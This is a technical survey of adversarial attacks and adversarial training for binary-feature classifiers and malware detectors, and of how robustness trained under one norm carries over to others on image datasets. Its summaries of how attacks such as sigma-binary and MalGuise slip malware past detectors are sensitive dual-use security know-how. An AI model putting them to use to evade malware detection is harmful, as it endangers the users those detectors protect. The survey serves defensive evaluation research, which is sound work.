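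The basic attack fooled a neural network on 80% of images of handwritten digits by flipping at most 7 of the 784 black-and-white pixels. Without the attack, the network read the digits with 99.0% accuracy. Tesseract, a widely used program for reading printed text, was even easier to fool. For about half of 100 four-letter words, flipping one pixel made Tesseract read a different English word.

Software that banks use to process cheques was harder to fool because it reads the amount twice, once in figures and once in words, and flags any mismatch. The attack made both readings give the same wrong amount on 19 of 111 cheques. For the cheques that the software misread with high confidence, the attack needed an average of about 12 bit flips in the figures and 15 in the words.

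These failures are avoidable on binary data. Balkanski and colleagues proved that some linear classifiers have at least one image in every class that keeps its label after many pixel flips. For ten classes and 784 pixels, their formula gives about 166 flips. But the proof uses classifiers with random weights, which would be useless for reading digits.

### The program must still work

Someone attacking a malware detector has to keep the malware working. Researchers often meet this requirement by letting the attack only add features. Adding an unused permission or code that never runs leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, while removing a system call could break it. If a program has only the first of three possible features, its vector is 100, and the attacker can reach 110, 101 and 111, but not 000. If s of m possible features are already present, the attacker can reach 2^(m−s) vectors,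 counting the original.

The add-only rule is a simplification. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) lists ways to make Android features disappear without removing what they do, such as renaming components, encrypting text and hiding the name of a system call until the program runs. Features can also depend on each other. If a detector records short sequences of system calls, adding one call can change several features at once. Most studies attack the feature vector rather than the program, so a successful attack doesn't guarantee that a working program with that vector exists.

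Removing features may not help an attacker much. When Podschwadt and Takabi attacked an Android malware detector with 500 features, a greedy attack that only added features got 32.8% of the malware past it, and one that only removed features succeeded on 25.4%. Without any attack, the detector missed 5.6% of the malware.

### Adversarial training on bit flips: the 2018 methods

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the min-max objective to binary inputs. The data were 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs, each described by which of 22,761 system functions it used. The attack could add any number of features, but only to the malware, because developers of harmless programs have no reason to make them look malicious.

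They compared four ways to search for the worst additions, each with 50 steps:

- **dFGSM** takes ℓ∞ sign steps of 0.02 through the fractional values, just enough in total to carry a feature from 0 to 1, and then rounds deterministically.
- **rFGSM** takes the same steps and compares each feature with its own random threshold.
- **Bit gradient ascent (BGA)** adds, at each step, every feature whose gradient is at least the root-mean-square gradient over all features.
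- **Bit coordinate ascent (BCA)** adds only the feature with the largest gradient at each step.

The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded each network. The last column gives results for an earlier greedy attack that directly raises the network's benign score.

| Trained on | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Earlier greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
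| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Every network resisted the attack it was trained on, but only rFGSM training gave broad protection. BCA training did almost nothing against the other attacks. BCA adds at most 50 features to a program, so the network never trained on the much larger changes the other attacks can make.

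Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute rFGSM's success to the variety of malware vectors it produces. Its random thresholds turn the same fractional result into different binary vectors, and over the course of training the network trained on about four times as many distinct malware vectors as it would have without attacks. BCA training added no variety by this measure. But variety isn't the whole explanation, because BGA training produced 3.5 times as many vectors and still left the network much weaker than rFGSM training did.

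Clean accuracy fell only slightly with rFGSM, from 91.9% to 91.3%, because two larger changes partly cancelled out. The network missed less malware, 5.7% instead of 8.1%, but flagged more benign programs as malware, 11.8% instead of 8.2%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the altered malware had come to resemble benign programs. A network that learns to flag such malware will also flag some benign programs.

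### Training on several attacks at once

Li and Li tried to cover more of the possible changes by running four attacks on each malicious app and training on the result that raised the loss most. Three were versions of PGD with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps, and the fourth used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes. This method is now called AT-MaxMA, and rFGSM training is called AT-rFGSM.

The norms in AT-MaxMA determine only the shape of each step. No norm budget limits how many of the permitted changes an attack can make in total. An ℓ1 step puts its whole length on one feature. Li and Li set that length to 1, so their ℓ1 attack flips one bit at a time, much like BCA, and can change at most 50 features over its 50 steps.

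*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that looks for signs of tampering. If the main detector classifies an app as benign but the second network flags it as suspicious, the system can set the app aside for further analysis or treat it as malware. Both networks train on a mixture of attacks that takes an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ step at every iteration, rounds each result and keeps the most damaging. The combination is called PAD-SMA.

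Li and colleagues also designed the second network so that its suspicion score is convex in the input. An attacker who has to fool both networks can maximise the main detector's loss minus λ times the suspicion score. When λ is large enough, the convex term dominates and this objective has a single peak, which a gradient search can find. Training can then use attacks close to the true worst case. However, the guarantee applies to fractional inputs, and a real attacker may choose a smaller λ.

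In tests on Malscan, a collection of Android apps, PAD-SMA kept at least 83.45% accuracy against 27 attacks. Accuracy fell below that only against mimicry, which copies features from benign apps, when the attacker could try ten or more such apps.

### σ-binary: a stronger test

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi retested these defences on 23,196 apps from Malscan, 11,583 of them malicious, each described by 10,000 binary features. Their attack, σ-binary, builds on σ-zero and its smooth stand-in for counting changes. Against a detector with no second network, it minimises

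$$\max\{z_1(x+\delta) - z_0(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\} \;+\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

where z₁ and z₀ are the detector's scores for "malicious" and "benign" and d is the number of features. The first term falls as the app looks more benign and stops falling once the benign score leads by κ. The second approximates the share of features changed.

Each step works much as in σ-zero. The attack then applies prioritised rounding and saves the result if it evades detection with fewer flips than any found before. It rounds during the search because the best fractional solution may not be close to the best binary one. Once the search settles, the attack varies κ to look for binary solutions on both sides of the decision boundary. For systems with a second network, it adds a penalty for looking suspicious and searches for a suitable weight for that penalty.

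| | Plain network | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.38% | 96.24% | 94.86% | 94.43% |
| False positive rate | 3.13% | 6.45% | 9.61% | 10.43% |
| Malware missed without an attack | 2.13% | 1.13% | 0.77% | 0.81% |
| Attack success within 10 flips | 94.75% | 51.35% | 23.32% | 36.34% |
| Attack success within 50 flips | 100% | 92.01% | 65.17% | 89.79% |
| Attack success with no flip limit | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |
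| Median flips in a successful attack | 4 | 10 | 30 | 13 |

The PAD-SMA column treats suspicious apps as malware. Adversarial training made attacks take many more flips but didn't stop them. An attacker limited to 10 flips beat the plain network on 94.75% of malicious apps and AT-MaxMA on 23.32%. Without a limit, the attack almost always succeeded against all four. Once the attacker knows about PAD-SMA's second network, the flip limit makes more difference than that network does. When σ-binary targeted only the first network, 3.32% of its attacks got through, compared with 94.56% when it targeted both.

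Four other systems paired a plain network with a tampering detector but used no adversarial training. The σ-binary attack evaded each of them on more than 90% of malicious apps by flipping at most 10 bits.

### How weak attacks flattered the defences

Without a flip limit, different attacks gave very different impressions of the same defence:

| Attack success, no flip limit | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
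|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| ℓ1-PGD | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| Mimicry | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| ℓ∞-PGD | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| σ-zero | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
| ℓ2-PGD | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
| σ-binary | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

AT-MaxMA still caught two-thirds of the malware under ℓ1-PGD but only about 3% under σ-binary, so testing with ℓ1-PGD alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. A shortage of flips can't explain the gap, because σ-binary succeeded on 65.17% of apps with 50 or fewer flips. AT-MaxMA had trained on ℓ1-PGD, so the network may have learned to resist that attack's search method, as the BCA-trained network did in 2018.

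Mimicry, which uses no gradients, did far better than ℓ1-PGD against AT-MaxMA. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. However, the gradients were still useful, since ℓ2-PGD succeeded on 91.75% of apps. ℓ1-PGD seems to have done worse because it follows them one bit at a time.

The results for PAD-SMA also depend on how thoroughly the attack searches. Even ℓ2-PGD, which is part of PAD-SMA's training, succeeded on 79.90% of apps when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tuned it, ran it for up to 10,000 steps and used prioritised rounding. This attack removed much of the robustness reported earlier, without σ-binary.

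### What the false alarms amount to

AT-MaxMA's clean accuracy is only 2.5 points below the plain network's, but this comparison comes from a test in which about half the apps were malware. Most apps that a real detector sees are harmless, so its false positive rate matters much more. Suppose it scans 10,000 apps, of which 100 are malware and 9,900 are benign:

| | Plain network | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA |
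|---|---|---|---|
| Benign apps flagged | about 310 | about 639 | about 951 |
| Malware missed, with no attack | about 2 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Share of flagged apps that are malware | 24% | 13% | 9% |
| Clean accuracy on this mix | 96.9% | 93.6% | 90.5% |

AT-MaxMA raises about 640 more false alarms than the plain network to catch one more unaltered malicious app. The loss of clean accuracy grows from 2.5 to 6.4 points. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many attackers alter their malware and how many bits they can flip.

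Li and Li found a possible reason for the false alarms in the features their hardened detectors relied on. An ensemble of networks trained on the same mixture of attacks gave more importance to weaker indicators of malware, such as a component for displaying Google's adverts. This helps against an attacker who targets the strongest indicators, but many harmless apps also show adverts.

### Training with a flip budget and a limit on false alarms

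An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before flagging an app, but more malware then gets through. A fair comparison therefore fixes the false positive rate or at least caps it. The 2025 competition that DeepTrust won set the cap at 1%, excluding any detector that flagged a larger share of benign apps. The training set had 75,000 apps, nine-tenths of them benign, with about 1.46 million binary features, and the test apps were newer.

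Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues gave the training attack an explicit budget of k flips. To save time, they adapted a method that reuses each batch m times and alternates between updating the weights and updating the attack. Each round works as follows:

1. Update the weights on x + δ, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the features.
3. Select k features that the attacker may change, either at random or by the size of their gradients.
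4. Add the sign of the gradient to δ at those features.
5. If δ now changes more than k features, reset randomly chosen ones to zero until k remain.
6. Clip δ so that every entry is −1, 0 or 1.

The program carries δ over to the next batch, so the attack doesn't start from nothing. Selecting features by gradient size generally worked better than selecting them at random. When the attack was too strong, with budgets of 75 or 100 and ten reuses of each batch, some networks detected less than half of the unaltered malware.

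DeepTrust is a sequence of detectors. If a strongly trained network is confident that an app is malware, that verdict is final. Otherwise, if a more weakly trained network flags the app as malicious or a separate check finds the app unusual, the weaker network decides. In all remaining cases, the strong network decides. The table shows how much malware remained detectable after the competition's attack.

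| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Adversarially trained, k = 75 | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Adversarially trained, k = 100 | 1.56% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| DeepTrust's weak network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepTrust's strong network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
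| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the detection rate at 25 flips and also seemed to improve detection of unaltered malware. But the networks that gained most produced about three to four times as many false positives as the ordinary one, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more apps of every kind. DeepTrust's weak network used the same budget and number of reuses as the network in the second row, but it was hardly more robust than the ordinary network and had a similar false positive rate. The two adversarially trained networks also differ in size and other settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the false positive rate.

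The full DeepTrust system did better than any single network at 50 and 100 flips and stayed within the 1% limit. These figures are probably too favourable, because the competition's attack used no gradients and had access only to the system's final score. The attack, a genetic algorithm, combined and mutated sets of flips and kept those that lowered the detector's malware score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues designed the sequence to make that score a poor guide, because the network that produces it can change from one attempt to the next. An attacker who could see inside the system could target both networks at once, as σ-binary did with PAD-SMA.

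A second attack altered the apps themselves, using only changes that an automated tool could apply without breaking them. DeepTrust still detected 77.7% of the malware after up to 100 feature changes, almost as much as with no attack. The same attack cut the detection rate of the baseline, a standard support vector machine, from 77.3% to 3.8%. The two attacks also assumed different knowledge of the detector, so the gap between 19.9% and 77.7% doesn't show how much protection comes from having to keep the app working.

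## Which attacks does a model trained on one threat model resist?

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from tests that use the same kind of attack as the training, such as ℓ1 attacks on an ℓ1-trained network. A real attacker can use a different kind. The sets of allowed changes overlap, so training against one kind of attack should give some protection against the others. How much depends on the norm, the data and the budgets.

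### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training on CIFAR-10

Besides the ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. They tested each network against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on 1,000 test images.

| CIFAR-10, trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ = 4/255 | ℓ1 = 2000/255 | Union of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
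| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

The ℓ1-trained network resisted the ℓ∞ attack much better than the ℓ∞-trained network resisted the ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, three-quarters of the ℓ∞-trained network's score, while the ℓ∞-trained network kept 16.4% under the ℓ1 attacks, a quarter of the ℓ1-trained network's score. The two networks' clean accuracy differed by only 1.2 points.

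The union column shows that images that survive the kind of attack a network was not trained on almost always survive the other kind too. The ℓ1-trained network withstood the ℓ∞ attack on 534 images, and it also withstood the ℓ1 attacks on 531 of those. For the ℓ∞-trained network, every image that survived the ℓ1 attacks also survived the ℓ∞ attack. An attacker who can choose between the norms therefore gains almost nothing over one who always uses the norm missing from training.

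The asymmetry depends on the budgets, and the ℓ1-trained network may have had the easier test. It faced an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and would probably do worse at 8/255. In straight-line distance, an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can move an image by at most 0.9, while an ℓ1 attack at 2000/255, or about 7.8, can move it by up to 2.8.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against shifts and rotations, which no norm describes well. When Tramèr and Boneh shifted images by up to 3 pixels and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 8.9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary network. A network trained on shifts and rotations kept 82.5% accuracy under those changes but 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

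### On handwritten digits, neither direction works

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the experiment on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and added ℓ2 training. Most pixels in these images are fully black or fully white.

| MNIST, trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ = 0.3 | ℓ1 = 10 | ℓ2 = 2 | Union of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
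| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

Here the ℓ1-trained network has no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, so its union accuracy is zero. The ℓ∞-trained network is no more robust to ℓ1 attacks than an ordinary network. Only ℓ1 and ℓ2 training protect against each other's attacks, and ℓ2 training transfers better.

The budgets may explain why ℓ1 training stopped helping against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. There, the ℓ∞ budget allows a straight-line distance of 8.4, compared with 3.2 for the ℓ1 budget, whereas on CIFAR-10 the ℓ1 budget allows the larger distance. The ℓ1-trained MNIST network therefore faced a far larger ℓ∞ attack, relative to its training, than the CIFAR-10 network did. The budgets can't explain why ℓ∞ training gives no protection against the smaller ℓ1 changes, which is due to what the ℓ∞-trained network learned.

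### Threshold filters

Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained digit network that Mądry and colleagues had published. Nearly all of its filters had tiny weights. The three exceptions each had one large weight, which made them simple brightness thresholds. One of them computes roughly

$$z = 1.34 \cdot \max(0,\; x - 0.3),$$

where x is the brightness of one pixel. Another has the same threshold, and the third switches on at 0.7. The table follows a background pixel, which starts at 0, through the filter above.

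| Brightness of the pixel | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Slope the attacker sees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where the filter's output is still zero. It can lower a white pixel only to 0.7, which is still well above the threshold of the 0.3 filters. The network has learned a very simple defence that works because the digits are almost purely black and white and the attack budget was fixed in advance.

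The defence doesn't protect against an attack that can change single pixels by more than 0.3. An ℓ1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten background pixels white, and each of them would activate the model's filters. But a gradient attack has trouble finding those pixels, because nearly every background pixel starts on the flat part of the threshold, where the gradient gives almost no information about which ones to raise. Small steps don't help either, because the loss barely changes until a pixel passes 0.3, and then it jumps.

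This is gradient masking, which shows up when attacks that use gradients are compared with attacks that use only the network's decisions. The table gives MNIST accuracy under each attack, at the same budgets as before.

| Trained on | ℓ1: SLIDE (gradients) | ℓ1: Pointwise Attack (none) | ℓ2: PGD (gradients) | ℓ2: Boundary Attack (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
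| ℓ∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| ℓ1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| ℓ2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

Gradient-based attacks are stronger than gradient-free ones on every network except the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. That network has 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE, the sparse gradient attack used in ℓ1 training, but only 12.1% when other ℓ1 attacks are included. Under ℓ2 PGD, its accuracy is 78.1%, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. In the examples Tramèr and Boneh plotted, the gradient-free attacks succeeded by moving at right angles to the direction PGD had searched.

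Li, Chen, Wang and Carin had earlier blamed the network's unusually small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would also hinder ℓ∞ attacks, yet PGD works well as an ℓ∞ attack. The network was 91.1% accurate under PGD and 98.5% accurate under a gradient-free ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ∞ attack never reaches the jumps at the network's thresholds, so it moves over a loss that is flat but smooth, which explains both the small gradients and PGD's success.

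Tramèr and Boneh think it is unfair to call the network's weakness to other norms overfitting, as some researchers have, because the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

It is harder to explain why the ℓ1- and ℓ2-trained networks did not learn thresholds. Masking would have lowered their training loss, since the ℓ∞-trained network has a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss that resisted attacks not used in training much better. The min-max objective does not guarantee this, and networks trained on all three norms together did learn thresholds.

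The CIFAR-10 networks show no sign of this problem. SLIDE, a gradient attack, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left it at 52.7%. An ordinary gradient attack can therefore expose this network's weakness to ℓ1 perturbations. Brightness values in photographs are spread over the whole range, which probably makes a fixed threshold much less useful.

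### Larger images and a range of budgets

A single test budget can mislead. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of an ImageNet-100 network trained on ℓ2 attacks. It seemed to resist attacks that warp the image slightly, but its accuracy collapsed once the warping grew stronger. They therefore tested each network at six budgets per attack and combined the results into one score:

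$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of this network at } \epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on this attack, at } \epsilon_k}$$

A score of 100 means that the network does as well at every budget as the best network trained on that attack. Scores are relative to the accuracy of these best networks, which averaged 60.5% under ℓ∞, with budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, and 67.5% under ℓ1. A score of 50 under ℓ∞ therefore corresponds to about 30% accuracy.

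| ImageNet-100, trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞ = 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 = 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2 = 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
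| ℓ2 = 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2 = 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The six other attacks are ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and simulated fog, snow and striped noise. These networks were not trained on any of them.

Increasing the ℓ∞ training budget up to 4/255 improved every score. Further increases kept raising the ℓ∞ score for a while but lowered the others. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points and the ℓ2 score fell by nearly 14.

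Training on ℓ2 attacks had no such side effect until the largest budget, where all the scores levelled off. It also transferred better to ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did to ℓ2 attacks. The networks trained at ℓ∞ = 16/255 and ℓ2 = 9.4 have similar clean accuracy, but the ℓ∞-trained one scores 29 points lower on ℓ2 attacks than on ℓ∞ attacks, while the ℓ2-trained one scores only 9 points lower on ℓ∞ than on ℓ2.

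Training on ℓ1 attacks gave partial protection against ℓ∞. As the ℓ1 training budget rose from 300 to 600 to 1,200, the ℓ1 score rose from 70 to 81 to 87 and the ℓ∞ score from 50 to 54 to 59. (The budgets are this large because each image has about 150,000 values.) An ℓ∞ score of 59 means an average accuracy of about 36% under ℓ∞ attack, compared with about 4% for an ordinary network. This agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 result and makes it less likely that their result was due only to their small ℓ∞ budget.

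All of these figures overstate robustness to untargeted attacks, because each attack had to push the image into one randomly chosen wrong class instead of any wrong class. In a smaller version of the study on CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues' best ℓ∞-trained network kept 71.3% accuracy at 8/255, about 20 points more than PGD-trained networks usually keep under an untargeted attack. They also had trouble training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks with large budgets on CIFAR-10, which they suspect was due to the small images, and left those networks out.

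### How do these networks fare against pixel-sparse attacks?

Zhong and colleagues ran Sparse-AutoAttack on ten public CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group.

| CIFAR-10, trained on | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
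| ℓ2 = 0.5 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1 = 12 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| ℓ0, with sAT | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| ℓ0, with sTRADES | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

The two ℓ0 rows use a separate network for each test budget, while the rows for other norms use the same ten networks for all three budgets. This gives the ℓ0-trained networks some advantage, but hardly enough to explain the gap at 20 pixels.

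Training on ℓ1 attacks carried over best to ℓ0 attacks, even though the two ℓ1-trained networks had the lowest clean accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because ℓ1 attacks are also fairly sparse. But the protection weakens quickly as the attacker is allowed to change more pixels, since recolouring twenty pixels can use five times the ℓ1 budget used in training.

The ℓ∞-trained networks are strong by the usual standard, and several were trained on extra generated images. They still misclassified more than 90% of images under a 20-pixel attack. Their training did give them some resistance to a 10-pixel attack, under which they kept over 20% accuracy while the ordinary network kept almost none.

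Public networks trained with different norms also differ in other ways, so comparing groups of them doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Two pairs allow a fairer comparison because the networks in each pair share a design and, apart from the norm, a training recipe. In the pair that used images from a strong generator, the ℓ2-trained network beat the ℓ∞-trained one at every budget, with 43.1% to 22.6% at 10 pixels and 10.2% to 5.9% at 20. In the other pair, the ℓ2-trained network led 30.6% to 25.0% at 10 pixels but trailed 4.9% to 6.7% at 20. The advantage of ℓ2 over ℓ∞ training is therefore less certain than that of ℓ1 training over both.

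The other datasets have fewer networks but fit the same pattern:

| Data and test budget | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ1-trained | ℓ0-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 6.1–11.6% | 17.3–18.5% | 41.6–50.2% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | – | 16.6% | 61.2% |

A weak attack can greatly overstate how well an ℓ∞-trained network resists ℓ0 perturbations. With up to 20 pixels changed, one such CIFAR-10 network kept 52.6% accuracy under SparseFool, an older sparse attack, but 25.2% under PGD₀ and 5.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

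Zhong and colleagues tested only pixel-sparse attacks, so their results don't show how well sAT or sTRADES resists ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks.

### What the Auto-ART comparison measured

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which presents an automated testing tool, reports results for a larger set of ten public ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, with published robust accuracies between 43.2% and 71.1% at ℓ∞ = 8/255. Their accuracy was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ figure when averaged over several kinds of attack, and 23.5 points below it under the most damaging kind. ℓ1 was the norm that every model resisted least.

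The direction agrees with the other experiments, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The tool includes dozens of attacks, but the comparison used six across the three norms, and only one, the gradient-based EAD, was an ℓ1 attack. Its budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 were all below the customary 12, so the test probably understates the weakness to ℓ1.

The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. The largest is almost ten times the usual budget, and attacks that large should fool nearly any CIFAR-10 network. The averages therefore depend heavily on which budgets they include, which Talluri doesn't state. The clean accuracies and the ℓ∞ robust accuracies come from the RobustBench leaderboard, not from new tests.

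In the results, the gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points. The abstract reports this gap as 23.5 points, but that figure is the drop from ℓ∞ to worst-case robustness. "Worst case" here means the lowest score on any one norm, so union accuracy could be lower.

The tool's check for gradient masking raises a further doubt. Its main signal is an average gradient *above* a set threshold, and it flagged two of the ten networks. The threshold filters on MNIST flatten the loss and make gradients small, so this signal would probably miss them. Another signal makes the same comparison that exposed the MNIST network, between attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't, but the tool reports masking only if at least two signals agree.

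### Pixel changes and program edits in malware

Threat models for malware can differ in more than the norm. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. The detector retrains every month on older malware plus 500 newly labelled programs to keep up with new kinds of malware.

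They attacked it in two ways. The first, ℓ∞ PGD with full knowledge of the network, slightly changes pixels across the whole image without checking that the program would still work. The second, MalGuise, edits the program itself. It redirects a function call to a new block of code at the end of the file. That block runs some instructions that do nothing, makes the original call and jumps back, so the program behaves as before. With access only to the detector's score, MalGuise searches for a good combination of up to six such edits, with 40 tries for each.

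The table gives attack success rates, averaged over five monthly tests.

| Detector trained on | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 2–5% | 70% | no consistent improvement |
| PGD at 8/255 | generally lower still | 9% | no consistent improvement |
| MalGuise edits | 100% | 100% | 3–5% |

The PGD figures for PGD-trained detectors come from versions trained on altered copies of both the old and the new programs. The 70% and 9% are for the most robust version, at a threshold that flags 2% of benign programs. Versions trained with altered copies of only the new programs did much worse.

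Training on program edits gave no protection against PGD. When the threshold allowed 1% or 2% false positives, MalGuise evaded most PGD-trained detectors about as easily as the undefended one, or more easily. Even within one norm, a detector trained at 2/255 usually failed against attacks at 8/255.

The failure of edit-trained detectors under PGD is the firmer result, because PGD succeeded 100% of the time. The opposite test could show only a small benefit, since MalGuise evaded even the undefended detector only 13% of the time. Li and colleagues think this rate was low because each edit affects a small part of the image, while the network mostly responds to larger patterns. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads the program's bytes directly.

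The test set also favoured the detectors. To compare all nine versions fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every version had detected before the attack, which left 54 to 541 programs per test. These programs were the easiest to recognise, so the attacks may succeed more often on malware in general.

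## Why does robustness under one norm fail under another?

The conflict is easiest to see in a linear classifier, because an exact formula gives the damage each kind of attack can do. The classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. For a correct label y of +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x + b). The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and an attacker must remove all of it to cause a mistake.

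### How much margin an attack can remove

Adding δ to the input changes the margin by y times the sum of all the wᵢδᵢ. The worst attacks follow the same rules as the steepest steps described earlier, with the weights in place of the gradient: ℓ∞ attacks move every value by ε, ℓ1 attacks spend the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, and attacks with k flips use the k harmful flips with the largest weights. Leaving aside the valid range for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the most margin each attack can remove is

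$$\ell_\infty:\ \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\quad \ell_1:\ \epsilon\max_i |w_i| \qquad\quad k\text{ flips}:\ \text{at most } \sum_{j=1}^{k} |w|_{(j)}$$

where |w|₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th largest weight, ignoring signs. Mathematicians call the sum of the |wᵢ| the dual norm of ℓ∞, and the largest |wᵢ| the dual norm of ℓ1.

The formula for flips gives only an upper bound because each bit can move in only one direction. Switching a bit on adds its weight to the total, which helps the attacker only if that weight favours the wrong class. If an attacker can only add features to malware, only the weights of absent features that favour "benign" matter.

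If an attacker can flip only one bit, the formula gives the largest weight, as it would under an ℓ1 budget of 1. If the attacker can flip every bit, it gives the sum of all the weights, as it would under an ℓ∞ budget of 1. The table compares two invented classifiers that each have 100 inputs and whose weight vectors have the same ℓ2 norm.

| Margin lost to the attack | One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 100 weights of 0.1 |
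|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 flips | 1 | 0.5 |
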